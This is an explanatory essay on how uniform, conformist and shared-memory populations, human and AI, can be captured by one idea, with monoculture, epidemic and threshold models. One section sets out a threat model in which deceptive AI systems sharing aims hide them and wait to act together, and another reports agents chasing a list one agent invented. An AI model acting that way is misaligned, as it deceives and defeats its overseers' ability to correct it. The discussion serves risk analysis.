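# How vulnerable uniform, conformist and shared-mind populations are to a single idea

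## In what ways can a population think alike?

A population can think alike in at least three ways. Its members may have the same dispositions, so they would all react to a given story in the same way. They may copy one another. Or they may share one memory, so that what one member records, the others remember. These populations can look much the same from the outside, since each consists of many people or machines that believe the same thing, but they respond differently to a bad idea.

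The worry that uniform populations are fragile comes largely from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole field planted with a single crop, and it has since spread to computing. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm, and noted that concern about such "monoculture" invokes the agricultural case. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examined the usual objections to algorithmic monoculture and found several of them weak. They also warned that a quick analogy with crops should convince nobody. That warning seems fair for ideas as well, because an idea, unlike a crop disease, has to persuade those it reaches.

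### The argument in steps

Take a false rumour that a safe and common blood-pressure tablet ruins the kidneys. The argument that such a rumour could take over a whole population has three premises:

1. The members share a weakness, or they connect so closely that one member's error becomes everyone's.
2. Someone finds, or stumbles on, an idea that exploits the weakness or the connection.
3. Nobody remains outside the idea's reach who could object or repair the damage.

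The conclusion is that the population is captured, meaning that one idea comes to direct the behaviour of all, or nearly all, of its members. This is a demanding standard. If everybody has heard the rumour but most people go on taking their tablets, the rumour has not captured the population.

The "or" in the first premise hides most of the difficulty, because a population can have a shared weakness without being closely connected, or the reverse. The second premise does not require an enemy, since an honest mistake can have the same effect as a lie. People who make the argument often leave the third premise unstated, though the argument depends heavily on it. If people in a town stop taking their tablets on Monday and a trusted pharmacist corrects them on Thursday, the harm is limited to that week.

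Members of a homogeneous population have the same dispositions, so they respond to the same input in the same way and share the same weaknesses. Their beliefs can still differ, since two people with identical temperaments may have read different newspapers. Homogeneity also comes in degrees. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) widened the definition of algorithmic monoculture from identical systems to ones built in similar ways, such as from the same training data. They found that systems built on one large pretrained model gave more uniform outcomes when developers trained only a thin layer on top of it than when they adjusted the model itself.

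In a conformist population, members move their beliefs or behaviour towards what they see others hold or do. Conformity is horizontal when it runs from peer to peer, with no common memory and no centre. A toy model in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) shows how little the content of an idea need matter. Two habits compete, and each instance of a habit produces one instance of its own kind in the next round and removes a tenth of an instance of the other. If the first habit starts with sixty instances and the second with forty, the second vanishes by the ninth round. The rules treat both habits exactly alike, so the first wins only because it started out more common.

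Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one member's mind changes another's. Villages that exchange letters once a month are loosely coupled, and colleagues round a table are more tightly coupled. Coupling is close to its tightest in a shared-mind architecture, where several thinkers read from and write to one store of memories, beliefs or goals. A belief can spread through such a store without any member addressing another.

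### Whether ideas copy themselves

The word "meme" is common in discussions of this kind. The biologist Dawkins (1976) coined it in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots, that passes from brain to brain by imitation. Dawkins also quoted a colleague, N. K. Humphrey, who made the stronger claim that a meme turns the mind that receives it into a vehicle for its own spread, much as a virus uses a cell.

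Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about how faithfully memes copy, and critics have challenged the point ever since. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argued that very similar versions of a cultural item may not be a case of memetic inheritance, even when a chain of causes links them. The mind that receives an idea often constructs much of it. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound but can't observe the meaning, so has to reconstruct it from context and background knowledge. A student who silently corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes does something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023), the meme theory has never become well established among scientists. The entry also reports the philosopher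 Daniel Dennett's replies that faithful resemblance is enough to make something a meme, however it comes about, and that some cultural items may be true replicators even if many are not.

The objection weakens the mind-virus picture, but it does not obviously make a uniform population less vulnerable. If minds rebuild ideas, minds with the same biases will tend to rebuild them alike. Claidière and colleagues point out that people settle on much the same "red" because their colour vision is so similar, while "crimson" varies from one speaker to the next. The tablet rumour might behave the same way. Among varied people it could drift into a dozen versions, some of them harmless. Among people who all distrust drug companies, whoever heard a garbled version would restore the accusation when retelling it. On this view, homogeneity gives people a common weakness and can also keep a spreading idea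 intact.

### Common-mode failure and contagion

Engineers distinguish two ways in which many parts of a system can fail together. In a common-mode failure, many parts fail at once because they share a flaw, without influencing one another. In contagion, the failure spreads from part to part. The test is whether the failure would still happen if the parts could not communicate. If a thousand people each read the same leaflet alone at home and stop taking their tablets, the failure is common-mode, because keeping them from talking to one another would not have prevented it.

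Two recent treatments of AI agents, programs built around a language model that plan and act with some independence, make this distinction. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list the spread of errors through a network separately from the correlated failures of agents that run on similar models. To illustrate the spread of errors, they ran a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Errors accumulated along the chain, and correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the result shows a gradual loss of facts rather than the spread of one falsehood.

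Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction more sharply in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that run several agents at once. They trace what they call monoculture collapse to the system's specification, because the builder chose one underlying model for every agent and so gave them all the same blind spots. Conformity bias, by contrast, arises while the agents interact. In their invented example of monoculture collapse, five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, miss the same new scheme and report high confidence because they all agree. In their invented example of conformity bias, a panel of agents is planning a product launch when an early speaker pushes for social media and the rest fall in line, so trade shows drop out of the plan. The fraud agents would have missed the scheme even if they had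 worked separately, but the panel might well have kept trade shows in the plan.

The distinction affects which remedies work. In a 2026 sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe the two as a structural and a dynamic route to the same false consensus. Blind voting, in which each agent answers before seeing the others' answers, addresses only the dynamic route. It doesn't help if five agents would have made the same mistake independently.

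Real cases can mix the two, since likeness can speed up contagion by leaving fewer people who would stop it. The sequel also notes that agents with a common model are worse at catching errors passed to them by other agents, because they are prone to the same errors. Similarly, *A simulation of the insurance industry*, a 2021 paper on insurers that use the same risk models, points out that firms with similar holdings may make a sell-off worse, and that several channels of contagion acting together can increase the danger disproportionately.

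### One rumour in four populations

Suppose first that the people of a town are varied and make up their minds independently, and that the rumour arrives as a leaflet through every door. A nurse throws it away, and so does a man who has taken the tablet for ten years, while some of their neighbours believe it. Plenty of people could object, but if nobody in the town talks, they do not help those who believed the leaflet. Variety preserves sound judgement in part of the population, but the others benefit from it only if there is some communication.

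A population can consist of identical minds that do not communicate. If its members have also had the same experiences, a leaflet will convince either all of its readers or none. A rumour that reaches a single household goes no further. If the leaflet succeeds, the only people left to object are those who never received it, and they would have believed it too.

In the third town people vary but watch their neighbours. One anxious household gives up the tablets, two others notice, and the rumour spreads from house to house as fast as people gossip. It may stall, because some people will stop only after seeing many others stop, and where nearly everyone still takes the tablets, copying encourages people to keep taking them. Some people doubt the rumour at every stage, although a doubter who conforms may stop doubting.

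The members of the fourth population share one memory. If it contains a false entry, such as "this tablet damages the kidneys", every member who consults the memory can find it. The claim can spread without neighbours persuading each other one by one, and members who read it may mistake it for something they already knew.

| Population | How the rumour enters | How it spreads | Who remains to object |
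|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, independent people | It must persuade each person separately | It does not | Many people, though they cannot help the others unless they start talking |
| Identical minds that never talk | One version that works on one works on all who meet it | It does not; each mind fails alone | Only those it has not reached, who are just as susceptible |
| Varied people who copy their peers | Through a few credulous people | From neighbour to neighbour, with chances to stall | People who resist copying, and circles it has not reached |
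| Minds with one common memory | Through one false entry | Every mind that consults the record meets it | Anyone with separate evidence, or an outsider |

Something close to the fourth case has happened on a small scale. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet to look it up, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Reid and colleagues write that the belief spread from agent to agent through the file system, with no message sent. That can only be true of the later steps, since o3's instruction to Sonnet was a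 message. They also report that the agents came from different developers and that it took a human to end the search. Variety therefore did not prevent the error, although each agent still had its own memory, which made this a much looser arrangement than a single shared mind.

A common memory can also go wrong when nobody lies or makes anything up. Hedden and Raghavan model people who arrive one after another and choose between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever has the better record so far. If the options are two medicines and the better one does badly early on by chance, everyone who consults the common record avoids it, so no new evidence arrives to correct the record. When Hedden and Raghavan split the people into groups with separate records, the population as a whole identified the better option more often in simulations of 1,000 choices, and they proved that the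 same holds whenever the sequence is long enough. They call the single-record case monoculture, though its members share information rather than temperament. A small amount of randomness, or a few people who ignore the record, can be enough to correct such an error.

### Everyone at once

The average number of people misled is a poor measure of this danger. Suppose a rumour has a one-in-ten chance of convincing any given person in each of two towns of a thousand people. In the town where people think independently and differently, it convinces roughly a hundred people every time. In the town of identical minds, it convinces everybody one time in ten and nobody otherwise. The average is a hundred in both, but the first town always has about nine hundred people, including doctors and pharmacists, who can look after the others and change their minds. When the rumour convinces the second town,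 nobody is left to do this. If recovery depends on people who weren't convinced, misleading everybody once is much worse than misleading a tenth of the people ten times.

In research on disasters and finance, systemic risk is the risk that the system itself collapses, as distinct from losses within it. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring, a single algorithm that pooled the estimates of many firms chose better candidates than the firms did separately. Thinking together can therefore improve average results, even if it also raises the chance of total failure.

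Hedden and Raghavan argue that using one hiring algorithm across all employers instead of many changes which candidates go without work but not how many, because the number of jobs is fixed. Total failure is a special danger only where everyone can lose at once and where people who escape are needed to repair the damage. A false rumour meets the first condition because any number of people can believe it. Whether it meets the second depends on what the rumour makes people do. If a population has only stopped taking a tablet, an outsider with better evidence can persuade it to start again. This is much harder if the population has also learned to distrust every outsider.

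## Why would one idea capture every copy of a mind?

Identical minds can all fall for the same idea without communicating. Talking to each other and sharing a memory add further risks, but a simple probability calculation shows how much similarity alone matters.

### Counting independent minds

Suppose a harmful idea reaches N minds that do not communicate, and each accepts it with probability p. If the minds are independent, the chance that all of them accept is p^N. If they are identical and in identical circumstances, they all accept or all refuse, so the chance that all accept is p. With ten minds and a p of one in ten, the chance that all accept is one in ten billion for independent minds and one in ten for identical ones. The expected number of believers is N × p in both groups.

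Most populations lie somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the responses of any two members, with 0 for independent minds and 1 for identical ones. The share of the population that accepts an idea will vary from one idea to the next, and its variance is

variance = [p(1 − p) / N] × [1 + (N − 1)r]

The first bracket is the variance for independent minds, and the second is the amount by which likeness multiplies it. A smaller group of fully independent minds would have the same variance if its size were

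effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

A thousand minds with a correlation of 0.1 therefore count as about ten. Adding more similar people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. A million of them would still count as about ten. If the correlation were 0.01, a thousand minds would count as about 91.

The formula describes how widely the share of believers varies, but two populations with the same effective number can differ enormously in their chance of total failure. Suppose a thousand people belong to ten clans of a hundred clones each, with no likeness between clans. The average correlation between two members is about 0.1. If each clan has a one-in-ten chance of accepting an idea, all ten accept it one time in ten billion. Suppose instead that a thousand people usually judge independently, but all react as one to a tenth of the ideas they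 meet, perhaps because those ideas touch a fear they all have. The correlation is again 0.1, but with the same one-in-ten chance of acceptance, everyone accepts an idea about one time in a hundred. To judge the risk of capture, one would therefore need to know whether there is some class of ideas on which everybody's weaknesses coincide.

### Searching for the idea that works

A population of identical minds and a varied one have the same average number of believers only if ideas reach them by chance, not if someone searches for an idea that will persuade them.

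Suppose one message in a thousand would persuade a given mind, and an attacker can test messages on a private copy of it. The chance of finding at least one successful message is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 trials and about 95% after 3,000. That message then works on every copy, however many there are. If the minds were independent, the same message would persuade only one in a thousand of the others, and the attacker would need about another thousand trials for each further person. Only one message in a billion would persuade three particular people.

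An attacker also benefits when minds are only partly alike. If the correlation is 0.1, a message that persuades one member has roughly a 10% chance of persuading any other. An attacker who finds a message that persuades one member of a population of a thousand can expect it to persuade about a hundred people, compared with one for a message picked at random.

This calculation assumes that trials take little effort and leave no trace, which is rarely true with people. Someone who has heard forty bad arguments against a blood-pressure tablet will be suspicious of the next one, and will probably tell a neighbour about the person making them. But an attacker who has a copy of a computer program can restore it to its earlier state after every failure. The search is therefore much more dangerous to minds that someone can copy and reset than to humans, however alike the humans are. The copies must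 also be in the same state when the message arrives, because two copies that have had different conversations may answer it differently.

Gwern's *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of human clones, describes a benign form of this search. A clan's teachers, having taught thousands of nearly identical pupils, would know in advance where the next one would go wrong. What the clan learned about itself would apply to all its members and perhaps to nobody else, so scientists could "cure cancer in Mikes". A manipulator who got hold of that knowledge could presumably use it too. But Gwern also expects clones to disagree a good deal about politics and religion, because people inherit such values only weakly. If that is right, identical genes would help manipulators least in the areas where manipulators tend to work.

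Defenders can also search for flaws. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that independent copies of one program should monitor themselves for flaws and attacks and notify the other copies when they detect one. The warning is useful because the copies are the same, so whatever threatens one threatens the rest. Sameness therefore helps whichever side gets its discovery to all the copies first. Minds that never communicate benefit only if someone outside passes on the warning.

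### The quarrel over identical software

Computer security experts have argued for more than twenty years about the danger of many computers running the same software, with Microsoft Windows as the main example. In 2003 a group that included Daniel Geer and Bruce Schneier published *CyberInsecurity*, which argued that software monocultures are dangerous and that Microsoft, as the largest creator of them, was the most dangerous. Geer and Aucsmith (2003), in *Monoculture*, then presented the case against monocultures and a reply to it. Geer feared cascades, in which each computer that an attack takes over begins attacking others. Such an attack spreads most easily among identical machines, because the same steps work on each one and the attack only has to find the next.

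The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) distinguished two reasons why common software suffers more from viruses and worms. More people attack a popular product because it is an attractive target. And when most machines run the product, an infection that tries a new machine will probably succeed. The first reason would hold even if the machines were not connected, since discovering an attack is worth more when it works on more machines, but the second depends on the infection spreading from one machine to another.

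Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive. Organisations standardise because one system is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and because they would otherwise need a version of each custom program for every system. Airlines also limit how many types of aircraft they buy, even though this makes it more likely that one design fault will ground the whole fleet.

Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, reconsidered the 2003 argument and found three flaws. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. Even the virulent Storm worm reached at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety takes money and expertise, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, the available variety is small. South American farmers grew hundreds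 of kinds of potato, whereas a company might run two operating systems. Schneier thought two were little better than one, and might even be worse, because an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

That last objection is compatible with the case for variety because the two concern different events. Take ten machines, each with a one-in-ten chance of having a flaw that an attacker can use. If the machines are identical, the chance that at least one is open to attack and the chance that all are open are both 10%. If their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is open rises to 65%, while the chance that all are open falls to one in ten billion. Variety therefore makes some breach more likely but a total breach much less likely. Which matters more depends on how much damage a single breach can do. If any one machine can give an attacker the password to the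 whole network, variety helps the attacker. Similarly, a town with varied inhabitants is more likely to contain someone who believes a dangerous rumour, and if that person runs the waterworks, the good sense of the others may not help.

A workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, reached a similarly mixed verdict. Birman and Schneider (2008) reported in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* that uniformity protects against attacks that exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up. Experts can prepare one configuration carefully, but if every machine has its own, some will almost certainly be wrong. But uniformity amplifies attacks on flaws in the software itself. The workshop participants believed that set-up mistakes were the larger problem at the time, though they had no data to confirm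 it. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws once those mistakes were gone. Similarly, a population taught by one excellent teacher might make few elementary errors but share all the teacher's blind spots.

Birman and Schneider also described a way to keep some of the benefits of both arrangements. Before running a program, a computer can randomly change details such as where the program stores things in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on those details will then fail on most copies. The protection is only probabilistic, and researchers have broken several versions of it. It also often works by making the program crash instead of letting the attacker take over, which helps little if the system must stay running. Still, it shows that copies can share useful behaviour while differing in what an attacker needs to know. It is unclear what the equivalent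 would be for a mind, since the habits of thought that make a mind persuadable may be the same ones that let it learn.

The argument over software monoculture was never clearly settled. Geer later granted in ACM Queue that there are advantages both to having all computers alike and to having them all different. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, considered the danger manageable for most systems but a national security matter for government systems.

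### Whether AI systems would go wrong together

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intended, and misaligned if it pursues others. Since 2020, some AI safety researchers have made the related argument that the advanced systems in use at any one time will probably be aligned or misaligned together, and to about the same degree.

Their reasons are mostly economic. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and adapt them to different tasks. Other organisations will find it cheaper to license the model than to train a rival. Competitors will tend to imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of models to help build the next, and may build directly on the old one, so a fault could pass to its successors.

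If the systems did share such a fault, there would be no aligned systems to counter the misaligned ones. There might also be little warning. A single deceptive system in a mixed population might act early because its developer could replace it with a system that had different aims. Deceptive systems with the same aims would have less reason to hurry, since a replacement would share those aims, and they could wait until they were able to act together. The alignment of the earliest advanced systems would then matter a great deal, because later corrections might come too late.

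Critics of the argument question how alike the systems would be, since two systems can use the same learning algorithm and still differ in their fine-tuning, the additional training that fits a general model to a particular job. Defenders answer that fine-tuning a sufficiently capable model mostly directs it to a task without changing its underlying aims. This disagreement is probably the most important one, because if fine-tuning can change a model's aims, systems with the same origin would not necessarily share the same fault. A competitor might also copy the parts of a method that make a model useful but skimp on the parts that make it safe, in which case aligned and misaligned systems would coexist.

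Another objection starts from humans, who have much the same brains and fairly similar upbringings, yet often deceive one another in small ways and get caught. Early, minor cases of AI deception might therefore give some warning. The reply is that conspirators can behave differently from petty cheats. Sailors who plan a mutiny keep quiet until they think they can win, so they can surprise their captain without any sudden jump in ability. Likeness doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since two identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself.

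The evidence in this debate is suggestive at best. Fighter aircraft of a given period have tended to look much alike, whichever country built them, but vehicles in general have not, so the lesson depends on which comparison one chooses. In some experiments, neural networks trained on different samples of data gave increasingly similar predictions as they grew past a certain size, but similar predictions need not mean similar aims. The argument is strong for literal copies of one model, where it needs no economics. For models that different companies train separately, its strength depends on how much their weaknesses overlap, which researchers can partly measure by comparing the models' errors.

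The argument is also about common-mode failure, but it doesn't involve an idea from outside, because faulty training would have given every copy the wrong aims from the start. The attacker's search can succeed even against systems with good aims, if one text can mislead them all.

### Varied hosts and the size of an epidemic

Disease adds contagion to likeness, and mathematicians have worked out what variety does to the size of an epidemic. Suppose each carrier infects three others on average in a fresh population, so that the reproduction number R is 3, and that people mix at random. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Over the whole epidemic, each person meets the infection R × z times on average. If everyone is equally susceptible, the chance of escaping all those encounters is e^(−Rz), and since the people who escape make up a share of 1 − z,

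1 − z = e^(−Rz)

When R is 3, z is about 0.94. Roughly 6% of hosts escape infection even when all of them are identical, because they happen not to encounter it.

Now let susceptibility vary from person to person around the same average. Epidemiologists often describe the variation with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve in which many people are harder to infect than average and a few are much easier. Its spread is given by the coefficient of variation, c, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Averaging the chance of escape over such a population gives

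1 − z = (1 + c²Rz)^(−1/c²)

When c is 1, this reduces to 1 − z = 1 / (1 + Rz), so z = 1 − 1/R. With R at 3, the epidemic reaches about 67% of the population. The share who escape rises from 6% to 33%, although the average person is as susceptible as before and nobody is immune.

The difference arises because the most susceptible people tend to catch the disease early, leaving a less susceptible population. In this example, by the time a third of the people have caught it, the average susceptibility of the rest has also dropped by a third. New infections begin to decline once 42% have had the disease, compared with 67% in the uniform population. The relative gap in how many people escape infection is wider for a more contagious disease. At a reproduction number of 10, a tenth of the varied population escapes, compared with about one person in 22,000 in the uniform population.

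If the tablet rumour spread this way, the third of the town that never believed it would include many of the people who are hardest to fool, and they could help the others. In the town of identical people, the only non-believers would be a few who hadn't heard the rumour. However, the calculation only compares populations with the same average susceptibility. A uniform population of sceptics, in which each believer convinces fewer than one other person, would have no epidemic.

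### What happens when biologists vary the hosts

Farmers and biologists have found that variety often protects living populations. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) describes the best-known success, in which Zhu and colleagues (2000) planted different rice varieties together. This controlled rice blast, a fungal disease, well enough to make fungicides unnecessary, and doubled the yield of one desirable variety. Results for wheat are less uniform. Across eleven studies of stem rust, mixtures had 28% less disease on average than single varieties, but some had more.

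Gibson and Nguyen then combined 102 studies of 81 host-parasite pairs. In experiments on crops, mixtures had roughly half as much parasitism as single varieties. In other hosts, mostly invertebrates, diversity reduced parasitism by about 20%. Ekroth and colleagues (2019) had earlier found a moderate reduction across 23 studies of hosts other than crops. The two analyses are only partly independent because they used many of the same experiments.

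Crops may benefit more for reasons largely unrelated to diversity itself. Plants of one commercial variety are almost genetically identical, and their resistance to a disease often depends on a single gene, so a parasite that overcomes that gene can attack the entire field. Growers also know which varieties resist which diseases and can choose a mixture accordingly, an advantage that a random assortment of hosts would lack. The crop result is the best guide to what happens when near-copies share one crucial weakness, but it probably exaggerates the benefit of ordinary variety.

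The pattern disappears in natural populations. Across 22 studies, Gibson and Nguyen found an average correlation of −0.03 between diversity and parasitism, which is indistinguishable from zero. King and Lively had called the protective effect of diversity "conventional wisdom" in a 2012 review. One explanation for the missing correlation is that parasites can create diversity. If they do best against the most common type of host, rare types become more common, and a population with a long history of disease may end up varied as a result. Among threatened species, less diverse populations did have more parasites, though that result weakened when Gibson and Nguyen used a looser definition of "threatened".

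These studies mostly concern the average amount of disease, but the arithmetic of identical minds implies the same average with bigger swings. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, tested for such swings by re-analysing 211 comparisons from 48 studies of animals and bacteria, drawn largely from the two earlier analyses. Diversity lowered the average success of parasites but had no significant overall effect on how much that success varied.

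Two details make that result less damaging to the simple theory. Among hosts that reproduce asexually, and so come closest to being copies, greater diversity cut the relative variability of parasite success by about half. Of eight factors tested separately, this was the only one with a significant effect on variability, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Paplauskas also expected variability to depend on how diverse the parasites were. A uniform host population facing one strain will be mostly susceptible or mostly resistant, so results will differ widely between populations. If there are many strains, one will probably be able to infect it, so uniform populations will fairly regularly do badly. The data on parasites that attack a single host species tended in these two directions, and the difference between the two cases was significant. But nearly all the studies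 with uniform parasites took place in laboratories and most of those with diverse parasites in the field, so the setting could explain the difference.

If this applies to ideas, any one rumour would capture either everyone in a uniform population or no one, but if the population meets enough different rumours, one of them would almost certainly succeed. An attacker who tries a thousand messages is deliberately exposing the population to that many.

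The protective effect of diversity on average disease was also clear only for parasites that specialise in one host species. For parasites with several host species, the effect was weaker and could have been chance. Some ideas probably likewise affect many kinds of people. A promise of easy money or a threat to one's children sways people of very different temperaments, so a population that varies in other ways would have little protection against such ideas.

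### Forging the colony's scent

Some caterpillars deceive ants, which is closer to the spread of a false idea than a fungus spreading through a field is. Ant workers recognise nestmates by a blend of waxy chemicals on their bodies, which they share by grooming and exchanging food. The caterpillars of some large blue butterflies have a coating similar to that of certain red ants' young. Workers that find such a caterpillar carry it home, where it eats the ants' brood or gets the workers to feed it. The caterpillar can deceive different workers with the same coating because they all apply the same test.

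Some invaders go much further. A young queen of the slave-making ant *Polyergus* enters the nest of another species, kills the resident queen and picks up her scent in the process. The workers then accept the intruder and raise her offspring. This meets the demanding standard for capture, since one false scent is enough to make the whole colony work for the invader.

Ant colonies and species differ, however, so a scent that works in one nest may bring a quick death in another. Ants as a whole are therefore much safer than any one colony. But a colony can't simply abolish its common test, because workers need some way to tell friends from enemies, and if each had its own standard, they would attack one another.

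### Minds can answer back

Ideas differ from crop diseases in an important way, because people and AI systems can assess an idea before they accept it, while a rice plant can't assess a fungal spore. If a thousand identical minds are good at spotting a certain kind of falsehood, all of them will reject it, while a varied population would include some who don't. Uniformity also makes a population quick to adopt true and useful ideas, whereas a plant gains nothing from catching rice blast. Being likely to accept an idea is therefore a weakness only when the idea is bad.

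Minds also alter what they pass on. A message that an attacker has tuned over a thousand trials may depend on its exact wording, so it could lose its effect when somebody retells it from memory. That would protect people who hear it second-hand, but not copies of a mind that each receive the original text.

Lastly, minds can be warned, unlike crops. A person who has heard how a fraud works may recognise it on the telephone the next day. Patches and antivirus updates do something similar for software, and Schneier credits them with limiting the spread of worms. A warning that convinces one copy will convince every copy in the same state, so a defender needs to find only one that works. But the warning must arrive before the harmful idea or still be persuasive afterwards, and if the harmful idea is sent to every copy in the same minute, there are no early victims to learn from.

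## When does conformity among equals spread an idea, and when does it stop one?

Identical minds that never communicate can all fail in the same way, but they can't spread an idea to one another. When people copy their neighbours, the copying can spread a rumour through a town or keep it out, depending on how many people already hold the idea, who acted first and who can see whom. Researchers have built several models of conformity among equals around these details and have tested some of them in the laboratory.

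### Waiting for others to act

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he also considered rumours, which some people believe at first hearing and others want to hear from several people first.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins in. The average threshold has risen only from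 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to one. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost the same.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the spread stops when F(r) = r.

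Under this rule, a crowd of similar people can be harder to capture than a more varied one. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that figure, nearly all of them do. When everyone's threshold is near 25, hardly anyone will start a riot, whereas a more varied crowd includes a few people who will act alone and a few more who will follow them. With still more variety, the number of rioters falls towards 50, because more people have thresholds so high that they never join.

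In the epidemic calculation, by contrast, variety in susceptibility made an outbreak smaller. The two models differ in what one exposure can do. A single carrier can infect an average person, so a disease can start to spread without unusually susceptible people. But an idea that most people adopt only after seeing 25 others do so cannot spread unless some people adopt it after seeing fewer.

The uniform crowd is also safe only against small groups of agitators. If everyone in the square would join a riot once 25 others were rioting, 24 outside agitators would draw in nobody, but 25 would draw in everybody. Anyone who could plant or fake 25 rioters would find this crowd easier to win over than one with a stubborn minority.

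Chance also matters. Granovetter imagined a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, where crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half therefore end with one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. An outbreak in one town and calm in the next may therefore be very weak evidence about the temperament of either.

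The riot of 100 is the more fragile of the two outcomes. When Granovetter simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to friends' behaviour than to strangers', it most often shrank to a single rioter, whereas the riot that had stalled at one rarely grew beyond five or ten. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) later found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to such small differences between crowds. Presumably someone who normally waits for two rioters will sometimes join after seeing one, which can carry the riot past a point where it would otherwise have stopped.

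### How large a minority has to be

People's thresholds are hard to observe, but experimenters can vary how many people act first. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then brought in confederates who always used a different one.

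In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the population. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name, and those who had tried it earlier had gone back to the old one. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one matched pair of groups, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

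Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a quarter of a population can overturn a unanimous habit. Players in the model use whichever name has served them better in their last dozen or so meetings. If a quarter of the population always uses the new name, a player will by chance meet mostly its users in about one of every 70 runs of twelve meetings. If only 15% always use it, that happens in about one of every 1,500 runs. Each player who switches makes the new name more common in everyone else's meetings, so above a certain point switches lead to more switches, and below it players switch back before others join them.

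Centola and colleagues say the critical share is not always 25%. In their model it grows with the number of past meetings people remember, but stays well below half even when they remember more than a hundred. It is slightly higher if people are attached to the old convention. Estimates from earlier theories and case studies ranged from 10% to 40%.

The task also limits what the experiment can tell us about beliefs. No name was the right one for a face, and the players gained only by matching. Someone deciding whether to give up a blood-pressure tablet has reasons to care about more than what the neighbours do. The result is strongest for conventions, such as what is polite to say on a forum, and there it is worrying. Like most people reading an online discussion, the players did not know how large their group was or how many people they were dealing with. Centola and colleagues cite research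 arguing that the Chinese government has rewarded people for joining social media anonymously and steering the conversation. If a quarter of the visible participants is enough to change a convention, it matters a good deal how easily someone can invent participants.

### Following the people in front

People can also follow others because they treat what others do as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal, such as a hunch or some experience, which is right with probability p. Each also sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. No one in the model wants to conform for its own sake.

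Suppose people are deciding in turn whether to give up the tablet, and each person's hunch about its safety has a 60% chance of being right. The first person follows their hunch. If the second person's hunch matches the first person's choice, the second person makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the second person tosses a coin. Once the first two have made the same choice, the third person follows them even if their own hunch differs. The fourth person learns nothing from the third person's choice, because the third would have made it with either hunch, so the fourth follows too, as does everyone after. This is a cascade, in which each person follows earlier ones regardless of their own evidence.

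If the first two people choose differently, the third starts afresh. After two people, the chance of a cascade on the right answer is 48%, the chance of one on the wrong answer is 28%, and the chance of neither is 24%. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.24⁵, or less than one in a thousand. In a long queue,

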